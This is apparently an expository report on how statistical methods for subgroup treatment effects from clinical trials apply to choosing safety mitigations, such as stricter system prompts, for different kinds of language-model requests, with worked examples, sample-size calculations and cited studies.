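# Choosing a Safety Mitigation by Input Type: Subgroup Effects, Treatment Rules and Inferred Failure Labels in Language Models

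## What a subgroup effect is, for patients and for requests

A safety mitigation is a step a developer takes to make a language model less likely to answer a given request badly. A request is one input together with the conversation so far. The mitigation might be a stricter system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words), a filter on its answers, a switch to another model, or activation steering, which changes the model's internal numbers while it writes. Most of these have drawbacks. A model told to refuse anything doubtful will give fewer harmful answers, but it will also refuse ordinary questions about medicines or self-defence. So the developer has to choose between using the same mitigation for every request and sorting requests by type, with a different mitigation for each.

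Doctors have faced the same choice for much longer. A randomised trial compares the average results of two treatments, but a doctor has to treat one person. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* points out that even in a strongly positive trial, some patients get no benefit from the better treatment and may still suffer its side effects. In a negative trial, some patients may still benefit. Statisticians have developed a vocabulary for this problem, and most of it also applies to requests, although some of its underlying assumptions don't.

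### A worked example

Suppose 30% of the requests reaching a model are harmful requests in disguise, and the other 70% are ordinary requests on a sensitive subject. A response fails if it gives harmful help or refuses needlessly. The developer can choose between two system prompts, a strict one and one that asks for careful answers. The failure rates below are hypothetical.

| | Disguised harmful requests (30%) | Ordinary sensitive requests (70%) | All requests |
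|---|---|---|---|
| Always strict | 10% bad | 30% bad | 24% bad |
| Always careful | 40% bad | 10% bad | 19% bad |
| Strict for disguised, careful for ordinary | 10% bad | 10% bad | 10% bad |

The last column is a weighted average: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 for the strict prompt, and 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 for the careful one. If the developer must use one prompt for everything, the careful prompt is better, so any sorting scheme has to beat 19%. Beating 24% would prove little, since the developer could do that by switching prompts. Perfect sorting lowers the rate to 10%, but it requires always knowing the type. A real system has to guess the type with a classifier, and wrong guesses reduce the nine-point gain.

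The careful prompt's overall lead is easily reversed. If disguised requests were more than 40% of the total, the strict prompt would have the lower overall rate. The strict prompt would also be better overall if the developer counted one piece of harmful help as worse than about 1.6 needless refusals, as many developers presumably would. Neither change affects which prompt is better within each type.

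### Definitions

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the standard account of causal effects, which he called Rubin's model after the statistician Donald Rubin. Each unit, whether a patient or a request, has two potential outcomes, one under each treatment. For a request, Y(1) is the outcome under the strict prompt and Y(0) is the outcome under the careful one, with 1 for a bad response and 0 for an acceptable one. The effect on that request is Y(1) − Y(0). The average effect is the mean of this difference over all requests, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. In the example it is 24 − 19 = +5 percentage points, so the strict prompt does slightly worse on average.

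The subgroup effect is the same mean within one group g, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = g]. It is 10 − 40 = −30 points for disguised requests and 30 − 10 = +20 for ordinary ones. Neither is close to the average effect of +5. Holland noted that where effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the unit of interest, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". The interaction is the difference between two subgroup effects, here −30 − 20 = −50 points.

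Groups can be coarse or fine. X denotes everything known about a request before the model answers (its topic, wording, language, length). The conditional average treatment effect, τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is the mean effect among requests with features x. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, treat the average, subgroup and conditional effects as the same quantity, conditioned on more or less information. They add that even the conditional effect is an average, because two patients with identical records can respond differently.

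A rule, d, assigns a treatment from what the decision-maker knows beforehand. Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules*, defined the value of a rule, V(d), as the average outcome if everyone received what the rule recommends. The best rule simply picks, for each x, the treatment with the best expected outcome. *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) writes the outcome under a rule with two treatments as Y(d) = Y(1)d(X) + Y(0){1 − d(X)}, so that V(d) = E[Y(d)]. Where the rule picks treatment 1, d(X) equals 1 and the second term vanishes. A fixed choice is a rule as well, one that ignores X. In the example the three rules have values of 24%, 19% and 10%, and low is good because the outcome counts bad responses. (Qian and Murphy use the opposite convention.)

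A request's true type is the one that careful human review would assign. A deployed system has only a predicted label from its classifier, so the rule has to be based on that label. The observed failure type is the kind of failure found after the model has answered, which is too late to help with that request.

### Prognostic and predictive features

A prognostic feature predicts how a patient will fare, while a predictive feature predicts which treatment will work better for that patient. *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers* illustrates the difference with a linear model in which the expected outcome is α₁X₁ + α₂X₂ + (β₂X₂ + β₃X₃)T, where T is the treatment. X₁ shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the treatment, so it is purely prognostic. X₃ changes only the effect of the treatment, so it is purely predictive. X₂ does both.

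This matters to developers because their logs often come from a single mitigation. Data from patients on one therapy generally cannot distinguish prognostic from predictive features, according to *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers*, a reference text from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group. In the running example, disguised requests fail four times as often as ordinary ones under the careful prompt, while ordinary requests fail three times as often as disguised ones under the strict prompt. A developer with only the first log would conclude that disguised requests are the problem, and one with only the second would conclude that ordinary requests are. Neither would know how often each type would fail under the other prompt.

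In logs from a perfectly sorted system, both types would fail at 10%. Type would look irrelevant, even though the rate is that low only because the system sorts by type. The Working Group describes a similar medical case, in which patients with and without a biomarker survive equally well on an experimental drug. Only a comparison with standard therapy shows that the drug helped patients with the biomarker and did nothing for the others.

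Cancer researchers still mistake signs of a good outlook for signs that a particular treatment works better. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, a review of immunotherapy for bladder cancer, warns that a high response rate among marker-positive patients in a single-arm trial "demonstrates nothing about prediction", because patients with a good outlook respond better to chemotherapy too. Similarly, a list of the topics on which a language model fails most often may be a sensible place to start looking for mitigations, but a developer cannot tell from it which one to use.

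### Interactions of size and of direction

Suppose instead that the strict prompt cut bad responses by 30 points on disguised requests and by 5 points on ordinary ones. The interaction would be large, but the developer would still use the strict prompt for everything, and a classifier would only add expense. As Bi and colleagues recount, Gail and Simon in 1985 distinguished quantitative interactions, in which the effect varies in size but keeps its sign, from qualitative interactions, in which the sign reverses. Sorting requests is useful in the running example because the interaction there is qualitative.

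*Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers* states that a marker needs a qualitative interaction to guide the choice of treatment. Cuzick (2018), in *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, argues that requiring any interaction at all is often a mistake. His main example is chemotherapy for breast cancer. Among women aged 50 to 69, the relative reduction in recurrence was similar whether or not the cancer had reached the lymph nodes (hazard ratios of 0.83 and 0.77, a difference well within chance). But the absolute benefit was 1.6 percentage points a year for women with affected nodes and 0.8 for the others, because the first group had a higher risk of recurrence to begin with. Chemotherapy is hard on patients, so a doctor might reasonably recommend it for the larger benefit but not for the smaller one. Cuzick receives a share of the royalties on a prognostic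 marker for prostate cancer, but his argument is mostly arithmetic and does not depend on trusting him.

Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*, describe a hypothetical treatment that cuts everyone's risk by a quarter but causes two serious adverse events per 1,000 patients a year. Over five years, counting those events, the risk of a bad outcome falls from 30% to 23.5% for the high-risk quarter of patients but rises from 2% to 2.5% for the rest. Across the whole trial it falls from 9% to 7.75%, so the treatment looks beneficial overall even though most patients would be better off without it.

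So the disagreement is partly about relative and absolute scales, and partly about what Y includes. If Y counts only the disease, the effect has the same sign in every subgroup, and the marker looks useless for choosing a treatment. Once Y also includes the harm from treatment, the sign can differ between subgroups. The rule about qualitative interactions seems right when Y includes every drawback of treatment, but misleading otherwise.

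Something similar happened with digoxin, a heart drug, in a trial with more than 7,000 patients. David Kent described a re-analysis of the trial at a workshop recorded in the National Academy of Medicine's *The Promise of Personalized Evidence-Based Medicine* (2019). Digoxin cut hospital admissions for heart failure by nearly 15 percentage points in the highest-risk quarter of patients and by 2 points in the lowest-risk quarter. When the analysts counted admissions for any reason, the lowest-risk quarter did worse on the drug, which Kent attributed to its toxicity.

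For language models, the usual side effect of a safety mitigation is needless refusal. If the developer in the running example measured only harmful help, the strict prompt would look better on disguised requests and no worse on ordinary ones, so the developer would see no reason to sort requests by type.

Real system prompts produce reversals like the one in the example, because a prompt that makes a model refuse more of everything improves its results on harmful requests and worsens them on ordinary ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. They converted H, the share of unsafe requests a model refuses, and FA, the share of safe requests it refuses, to points z on a normal curve. The difference z(H) − z(FA) measures how well the model's refusals separate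 unsafe from safe requests. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)], is a threshold for refusing, so a lower value means the model refuses more readily. The prompts mostly changed the criterion. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing (average c = 0.30) than under prompts that stressed answering (0.55), while separation changed by a smaller amount and less consistently.

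The running example exaggerates this, since its two prompts are about 0.9 apart on the same scale, compared with 0.25 for the real prompts. The three frontier models in the experiment answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, so the evidence is mainly about the ten open-weight models.

*Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper reversal in models that take images as well as text. Some of the test requests paired a harmless image with a harmless question that became harmful in combination. On Qwen3-VL, a prompt to assess the safety of the image cut harmful compliance with these requests from 50.5% to 7%, but raised refusals of safe requests from 3% to 56.5%. On Kimi-VL, the same kind of prompt had almost no effect. Harmful compliance went from 97% to 96%, and refusals of safe requests went from 3% to 1%.

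### Where the analogy with patients breaks

Subgroup effects are calculated the same way for patients and requests, but a developer can gather evidence that a doctor cannot. Holland's "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" is that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit. He allowed that one can sometimes come close, as when flicking a light switch on and off. This works if the response does not depend on when the test happens (temporal stability) and the first test does not affect the second (causal transience). A patient who has had chemotherapy is far from meeting the second condition. A model with fixed weights and a fresh conversation nearly meets both. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) relied on this to observe the same simulated survey respondent under any treatment.

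Models usually pick their words partly at random, so one run gives only one possible answer. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that to find out what a model might have answered to a different prompt, we should simply run it on that prompt enough times to estimate the probabilities. Other researchers favour a more complicated method, which biases the alternative answer towards the original one and needs access to the model's sampling process. The simple method seems to be enough for choosing a mitigation, because the choice depends only on how often each mitigation fails.

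A developer can therefore run one request 200 times under each prompt and get a decent estimate of the effect on that request alone. No ordinary trial gives a doctor such an estimate for a single patient. But even a thousand runs of one request are evidence only about that request, and learning about a type takes a fair sample of requests of that type. The developer also can't rerun the user. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which two models answer a prompt, but the person sees and rates only one answer, selected at random. The other answer has no rating, so the developer is in the same position as the doctor for any outcome that depends on how people react.

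The treatment is also less well defined than a drug with a known formula and dose, because many different texts could count as "a strict prompt". *Compared to What?* (2026) calls every change of prompt a compound treatment, because it combines the intended change with a particular wording. The wording can matter a good deal. When Gupta and Tanwisuth made their instructions more explicit and added a default for doubtful cases, the criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.36, a drop of more than half the gap between the refusing and answering prompts. A subgroup effect found with the wordings that researchers tried may not hold for others.

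Adversaries can also change their requests in response to safeguards, whereas a tumour's receptor status stays the same when a hospital publishes its treatment guidelines. They can reword a harmful request until a classifier takes it for an ordinary one, then send many more like it. This changes the features of disguised requests, their share of the total and their failure rates, so last month's estimates may no longer apply. In the running example, the best fixed choice would change if the share of disguised requests rose from 30% to just over 40%.

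Developers also replace models and classifiers within months, whereas a drug is still the same molecule ten years after its trial. A drug trial that takes years can therefore be worth running. The contrast between Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL suggests that a prompt's effects may not carry over from one model to another, so after each replacement the developer has to measure the subgroup effects again or risk relying on the old pattern.

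## Randomised comparisons: estimating subgroup effects and the value of a rule

A developer can measure a subgroup effect with the same design as a drug trial. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 2,000 requests gets the strict or the careful prompt from the running example. The toss doesn't depend on the request, so the two arms will contain about the same share of each kind of request, such as disguised requests, long requests and requests in French. Any large difference in failure rates must then come from the prompts.

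A subgroup effect is estimated by making the same comparison within one type of request. Each arm receives about 300 disguised requests and 700 ordinary ones. At the failure rates assumed earlier, 30 of the 300 disguised requests fail under the strict prompt and 120 of 300 fail under the careful one, so the trial recovers the effect of −30 percentage points. The standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀], or 3.3 points, where p is the failure rate, n is the number of requests, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the strict and careful prompts. For ordinary requests, the effect is +20 points, with a standard error of 2.1.

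The developer has to assign types from the request alone. If types depended on something that happened afterwards, such as whether the model refused, requests of the same type would no longer be comparable across arms, despite the coin toss. The strict prompt makes the model refuse many ordinary requests, so the refused requests in that arm would be a different mix from those in the other.

Subtracting one subgroup effect from the other gives the interaction of −50 points, with a standard error of √(3.3² + 2.1²) = 3.9 points. The estimate is almost 13 standard errors from zero, and statisticians usually call a result significant when it is at least about two away.

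### Why the interaction needs its own test

Testing each group separately, without that last subtraction, can suggest that a treatment works in only one group when it works equally well in both. Horgan (2021), in *p value variability and subgroup testing*, calculated how often this happens. Suppose a treatment works equally well for men and women, and a trial has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. If half the participants are men, each sex on its own has only about 50% power. Significance in both sexes, in neither, in men only and in women only are then equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that the treatment will appear to work in only one sex.

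*Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) describes a hypothetical trial of a blood pressure drug in 760 patients. The drug multiplies the risk of death by 0.71 in patients under 50 and by 0.73 in older patients. Only the result for older patients is significant, because there are 500 of them and only 260 younger ones. The non-significant result does not show that the drug fails in younger patients, whose estimated benefit is slightly larger. The interaction test gives p = 0.89, so there is no evidence that the drug's effect differs between the two age groups.

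This mistake is common in published research. *A scoping review of statistical methods in studies of biomarker-related treatment heterogeneity* (Sollfrank, Linn and colleagues, 2023) examined 31 breast cancer studies from 2019. Twenty-one claimed that a treatment's effect depended on a biomarker. Thirteen of these claims had a significant interaction test behind them, but the other eight relied on p-values within subgroups. Some of the eight may still be true, but those p-values are weak evidence for them.

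### The choice of scale

An interaction can be present on one scale and absent on another. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, illustrate this with a British trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. The outcome was any later hip treatment, usually a splint. When doctors strongly suspected a problem, ultrasound lowered the treatment rate from 97% to 68%. When suspicion was moderate, it lowered the rate from 32% to 28%.

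| Scale | Strong suspicion | Moderate suspicion | Interaction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of treatment rates | 0.71 | 0.86 | p = 0.14 |
| Difference in treatment rates | −28 points | −4 points | p < 0.001 |
| Odds ratio | 0.08 | 0.81 | p < 0.001 |

The results differ because "the same effect in both groups" means something different on each scale. The rate in the moderate group would fall from 32% to 23% if the ratio were the same in both groups, to 4.1% if the difference were the same, and to 3.5% if the odds ratio were the same. The observed rate of 28% is compatible only with the same ratio. That conclusion depends on counting the infants who were treated. When White and Elbourne took the ratio of the rates of *avoiding* treatment, the interaction was highly significant again. Similarly, a developer who works with ratios could find an interaction in success rates but none in failure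 rates from the same runs.

White and Elbourne advise researchers to choose in advance the scale on which they expect the groups to be most alike. This advice suits a researcher checking whether a trial's overall result applies to everyone, but a developer choosing between mitigations needs to know how many bad responses each would prevent. The difference in failure rates seems the natural scale for that, since the value of a rule is itself an average of outcomes. The choice of scale matters less when the effect changes direction, because if the strict prompt helps one input type and harms another, it does so on every scale.

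### How many runs an interaction takes

For a comparison of two equal arms, the total number of runs needed is approximately

N = 4 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where p is the failure rate, δ is the effect to detect, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. With failure rates near 20% and an effect of 5 points, N is 4 × 0.16 × 7.85 / 0.0025, or about 2,000.

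Now suppose there are two equally common input types, and the developer wants to detect a 5-point difference between the mitigation's effects on them. Each subgroup effect is estimated from half the runs, so it has twice the variance of the overall effect. The variances add when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall effect and twice its standard error. To compensate, the developer needs four times as many runs, about 8,000. With only 2,000, the chance of detecting the difference is about 29%.

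Interactions are also often smaller than main effects. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gets its figure of 16 by assuming that the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which quadruples the required sample again, to 32,000 runs in this example.

That assumption is too gloomy for the interactions that matter most to a developer. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes interactions by shape, according to whether the effect in the second group is reversed, absent or merely weaker. Here is what the shapes mean for two equally common types with failure rates near 20%:

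| Effect on the first type | Effect on the second type | Interaction | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | +5 points | 10 points | 2,000 |
| −5 points | none | 5 points | 8,000 |
| −5 points | −2.5 points | 2.5 points | 32,000 |

Reversals take the fewest requests to detect, and they are also the main reason to sort requests. About 100 requests would be enough to detect the 50-point interaction in the running example.

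Rare types need more runs. If one type made up only 5% of requests, detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 42,000 runs on ordinary traffic. A developer with a stock of labelled requests can bring this back down to 8,000 by testing equal numbers of each type, whereas a hospital has to wait for patients with a rare condition to arrive.

### Risk modelling and effect modelling

Researchers have traditionally tested one characteristic at a time, such as age, then sex, then blood pressure. Each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Kent and colleagues also objected that patients differ in many ways at once, so two groups defined by a single characteristic usually have similar average risks, and a treatment looks about equally useful in both. Groups defined by a prediction that combines many characteristics differ much more in risk. In large trials, the quarter of patients at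 highest predicted risk often have 5 to 20 times as many bad outcomes as the quarter at lowest risk. Kent and colleagues noted that even a mediocre prediction tool can detect differences in benefit better than strong risk factors tested one by one.

In 2020 an expert panel published the PATH statement (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity), which describes two ways of using many characteristics together. In risk modelling, analysts predict each patient's risk of the outcome, ignoring which treatment the patient received, and then compare the treatments within bands of predicted risk. In effect modelling, they predict the treatment effect, using either a regression with interactions or machine learning. According to *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, the panel recommended risk modelling whenever a trial finds an overall effect. It recommended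 effect modelling where researchers already had good reason to suspect that particular characteristics change the effect, because effect models easily fit noise.

Risk modelling can show how a treatment's absolute benefit varies between patients. Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren (2021), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, re-analysed a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs in 30,510 heart attack patients. Mortality was 6.3% on tPA and 7.3% on streptokinase. Using a risk model with six predictors, they found that the advantage of tPA grew from 0.2 percentage points in the lowest-risk quarter of patients to 2.4 in the highest. They detected no interaction on the relative scale (p = 0.30). Cuzick's breast cancer example shows the same pattern for chemotherapy.

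Huber, Beilstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, applied the same approach to 3,010 patients from a stroke trial of alteplase. They first predicted each patient's chance of being alive and independent after six months, using age, stroke severity and other characteristics but not the treatment. They then tested whether the effect of alteplase varied with this prediction, divided the patients into quarters by this prediction, and compared alteplase with placebo in each quarter. Alteplase had no clear effect overall (a 1.5-point difference, well within chance), but there was strong evidence that its effect varied with the prediction (p = 0.0003). It may have helped patients with poor prospects and harmed those with the best.

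Risk modelling would work badly in the running example. When half of the requests run under each prompt, 25% of disguised requests and 20% of ordinary ones fail. A model that ignores the prompt would therefore predict similar failure rates for the two types, even though the prompts have large and opposite effects on them. Risk modelling relies on one treatment being broadly better and making more difference to people at higher risk. Mitigations that reduce harmful help but increase needless refusals don't fit that pattern, so a developer will often need an effect model, or at least a test of an input type chosen in advance.

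Effect models have the weaker record. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and covered 162 trials.

| | Risk models | Effect models |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed that effects differed between patients | 23 | 31 |
| Claims the reviewers judged credible | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

The gap between 87% and 32% partly reflects the scoring. The reviewers gave credit for testing few characteristics and for having prior evidence, and a risk model meets both criteria almost automatically. One of the reviewers, David Kent, also led the work on the PATH statement. The effect models still had real weaknesses. They tested a median of 17 characteristics each, usually with little prior evidence, and only ten of the 41 had their predictions checked on outside data. The reviewers found nine of those ten credible.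 The obvious remedy for a developer is to test an effect model on a fresh batch of requests, which is far easier than finding a second trial.

The review also supports continuing to look for subgroup effects, because in 24 of the 65 reports (37%) the differences were credible and large enough to change treatment for some patients.

### Causal trees and forests

Many of the effect models in the review were causal forests, which consist of many causal trees. Susan Athey and Guido Imbens introduced causal trees in 2016. To build a tree, an algorithm searches the requests' features for the split that makes the treatment effects on the two sides most different. It might put requests that mention a medicine on one side and all other requests on the other. It then keeps splitting each side in the same way until the groups are too small to split further. The estimated effect in each final group,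 or leaf, is the failure rate under one prompt minus the rate under the other.

The algorithm picks splits where the effects look different, and some of them look different only by chance. Estimating the effects from the same data therefore exaggerates the differences. Honest splitting avoids this by dividing the requests at random into two halves. The algorithm chooses the splits using one half and estimates the effects in the leaves using the other, so chance differences that influenced the choice of splits don't bias the estimates.

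A forest grows hundreds or thousands of such trees, each on a random part of the data. To predict the effect for a new request, it gives more weight to past requests that share a leaf with it more often. This smooths out the arbitrary boundaries of any single tree.

Honest estimation removes a bias, but the effect estimates can still be imprecise. If a developer has 2,000 requests and uses 1,000 to choose the splits, a leaf with a tenth of the other 1,000 contains about 50 requests per prompt. At a 20% failure rate, the standard error of the effect in that leaf is 8 percentage points. The PATH review describes two reports that used causal forests on the same pair of trials of intensive blood pressure treatment. Only one found that the effect differed between patients.

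A more convincing result came from a trial of two devices for guiding a breathing tube, a bougie and a stylet. The trial found no significant difference overall. Its analysts fitted a causal forest and checked the predictions on a separate part of the trial, where the forest identified a quarter of patients who did better with the stylet (p = 0.02 for the interaction).

### Why averaged predictions can miss a group's effect

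After fitting a forest, a developer may want to know the effect on a whole type of request. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) showed that averaging the predictions for all requests of that type can give a wrong estimate, even if the data come from a randomised experiment and the model is correctly specified.

When effects are measured as differences, the true individual effects average to the group's effect, but a model's estimates of them may not. The model learns to minimise its error over all the data, and it typically pulls unusual predictions towards the overall mean. Its errors may roughly cancel across the whole dataset but all go in the same direction within a small group. In the running example, a model might predict −15 points for disguised requests when the true effect is −30, and averaging over 300 such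 requests would still give about −15.

Persson and colleagues examined this in an experiment at the travel site Booking.com, with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. The company wanted to know how much a free benefit increased hotel bookings in each country. The averaged predictions varied much less between countries than the measured effects did. They were closest to the measured effects in the five countries that supplied over three quarters of the data, and some were far off in countries that supplied little. Part of the gap may be due to changes over time, since the company had trained its model on a similar experiment a year earlier and the new one ran from January to March 2020, when the pandemic was beginning to disrupt travel.

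Even the true subgroup ratios don't simply average to the overall ratio. In the running example, the strict prompt multiplies failures by 0.25 for disguised requests and by 3 for ordinary ones, so the weighted average is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 3, or about 2.2. But the overall failure rates are 24% under the strict prompt and 19% under the careful one, a ratio of only 1.26. Getting 1.26 from the subgroup ratios requires also weighting each one by the subgroup's failure rate under the careful prompt. The simple average can also be too low, although Persson and colleagues state that it can only err upwards. If failures fall from 10% to 5% in one half of the requests and rise from 40% to 80% in the other, the average ratio is 1.25, but the true overall ratio is 42.5/25 = 1.7.

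Persson and colleagues test for this bias by comparing the averaged predictions with the plain difference between arms within the group. Where the two differ, they recommend correcting only part of the gap for small groups, because the experimental estimates for those groups are noisy too. A developer who has randomised data and cares about a few known types can usually skip the predictions and report the plain difference.

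### Estimating the value of a rule

*Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* distinguishes risk and effect modelling from a third family of methods, which produce a rule directly by sorting patients into those who benefit and those who do not. An ordinary two-arm trial contains the data to evaluate a rule produced by any method, even if nobody followed the rule during the trial. Some requests received, by chance, the prompt that the rule would have recommended, and their failure rate estimates the rule's value. In the 2,000-request trial, about 1,000 requests received the prompt recommended by the rule "strict for disguised, careful for ordinary", and about 10% of them failed.

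This estimate ignores the other 1,000 requests. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) uses them too. Bian, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative Learning of Individualized Treatment Rules from Multiple Studies*, give the formula, which in this report's notation is

V̂(d) = (1/n) Σ [ 1{Tᵢ = d(Xᵢ)} × (Yᵢ − m̂ᵢ) / πᵢ + m̂ᵢ ]

The sum runs over all n requests. Yᵢ is 1 if the response to request i was bad and 0 otherwise. Tᵢ is the prompt the request received, and d(Xᵢ) is the prompt the rule recommends given the request's features Xᵢ. The indicator 1{Tᵢ = d(Xᵢ)} is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. πᵢ is the probability that the request would be assigned the prompt it received, which is 0.5 here. m̂ᵢ is a model's prediction of the failure rate for a request like this under the recommended prompt.

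Every request contributes a prediction, and the matching requests also contribute a correction for the prediction's error. Dividing this correction by 0.5 doubles it, to account for the requests that did not match. Suppose the model correctly predicts a failure rate of 10% for every request. A non-matching request then contributes 0.10, a matching failure contributes (1 − 0.10)/0.5 + 0.10 = 1.90, and a matching success contributes (0 − 0.10)/0.5 + 0.10 = −0.10. If half the requests match and a tenth of those fail, the average contribution is 0.10.

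Now suppose the model is badly wrong and predicts 30%. The contributions become 0.30, 1.70 and −0.30, and the average is still 0.10. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because, in large samples, it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the assignment probabilities are right. In a randomised trial the developer sets the probabilities, so a poor model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. With ordinary logs the probabilities are usually unknown, so a poor model can bias the estimate.

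The same formula gives the value of each fixed choice, and the best of these is the baseline for judging a rule. A rule and a fixed choice can produce different results only on requests where they assign different mitigations. In the running example, the rule and "always careful" differ only on disguised requests, so the rule's gain is the share of those requests times the effect on them, 0.3 × 30 = 9 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. Even a large subgroup effect therefore changes the overall failure rate little if the subgroup is tiny. For example, a 30-point improvement on 1% of requests lowers the overall rate by 0.3 points.

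All of this assumes that the developer evaluates the rule on requests that were not used to choose it, since otherwise its estimated value will be too high. Some medical trials go further and randomly assign patients either to the treatment a rule recommends or to a fixed treatment, as a later section describes.

### Running every request under every mitigation

A developer can test a language model on the same request under more than one prompt. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six models on advice about giving up smoking. It combined personas with questions in 48 ways and ran each combination five times with a special system prompt and five times without, for a total of 2,880 responses. This crossed design with repeats compares responses to the same request, so differences in difficulty between requests don't add noise to the comparison.

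*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes each score as the sum of two parts, a mean that belongs to the question and random noise. For failures, the mean is the request's failure probability under a given prompt, and the noise comes from the model's random choice of words. If a developer runs n requests k times under each prompt, the variance of the estimated average effect is

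(s² + 2v/k) / n

where s² is the variance of the true effects from one request to another and v is the average variance between runs of the same request. More repeats shrink only the second term, whereas more requests shrink both. Suppose the effects have a standard deviation of 20 points and v is 0.12, which is plausible for failure rates near 20%.

| Requests | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Standard error of the average effect |
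|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.9 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.7 points |

For the same 10,000 runs, 5,000 different requests give a better estimate than 500 requests run ten times. Going from ten repeats to a hundred barely improves the estimate. The same applies to interactions, because a request's type doesn't change between runs. If the effects vary this much within each of two equally common types, detecting a 5-point interaction takes at least 500 requests, however often the developer repeats them. Repeats are most useful when suitable requests are scarce, or expensive to write and label.

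Analysts go wrong when they count each run as independent evidence. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models edited large code files, with 36 tasks repeated 13 times each, giving 468 paired differences per model. Repeats of a task were so similar that the variance was 2.4 to 12.4 times what 468 independent differences would give, depending on the model and the outcome. At the high end, the 468 differences held only as much information as about 38 independent ones, close to the number of tasks. The researchers had planned to get enough statistical power by adding repeats, but they concede that this plan no longer applies because their power depends on the 36 tasks.

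The usual remedy is to average the repeats first, as *Same Question, Different Answers* does, or to resample whole questions when calculating the uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does the resampling automatically. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases of one question in the same way, because they aren't independent either. Averaging repeats may not be enough by itself. The 48 combinations in the smoking study share questions and personas, so they probably amount to fewer than 48 independent cases.

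The crossed design can also reveal how many requests a mitigation makes worse. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025) explain in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* why an ordinary trial generally can't do this for patients. If one drug helps 80% of patients and harms 20%, and another helps 60% and does nothing to the rest, both have an average effect of 60 points. Since each patient provides only one outcome, trials of the two drugs could produce identical data. Repeated runs let a developer check each request directly. With 200 runs per prompt and failure rates near 20%, the standard error of the estimated effect on a single request is 4 points, so only large harms would show up.

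The design therefore identifies the effect of each mitigation on the failure probability of each request in the test. Extending the result to new requests still requires a representative sample of requests, however many times each test request is repeated. If a developer writes 500 disguised requests from ten templates, the test may provide a lot of evidence about those ten kinds of disguise but very little about any other.

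The design also doesn't cover users who react over several turns. Suppose the strict prompt makes the model refuse a question about drug doses. One user gives up, another explains that she is a nurse, and a third splits the question into innocent-looking parts. A developer can replay the logged conversation under the careful prompt, but the user's next message in the log is a reply to a refusal that no longer happens. A second language model could play the user, but the result would then depend on how closely it imitates real users. To measure the effect on real conversations, the developer has to randomly assign a mitigation to each whole conversation, or to each user if people return. Each conversation then happens under only one mitigation, so the developer again needs the sample sizes of an ordinary trial.

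## Simulations and replications: searching the data for subgroups

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real difference. Suppose a developer compares two mitigations on 20 types of request, and the two work equally well on every type. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 40 tests it is 87%.

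Searches usually involve far more than 40 tests. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, describe a search that cuts each patient characteristic at four points and combines the resulting conditions in pairs, such as "over 60 and with a small tumour". Two characteristics can produce up to 136 candidate subgroups. Many of these contain mostly the same patients, so the search is less likely to produce a false alarm than 136 independent tests. In one of their examples, searching ten overlapping subgroups exaggerated the best result about as much as searching four independent ones would.

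### Star signs and heart failure

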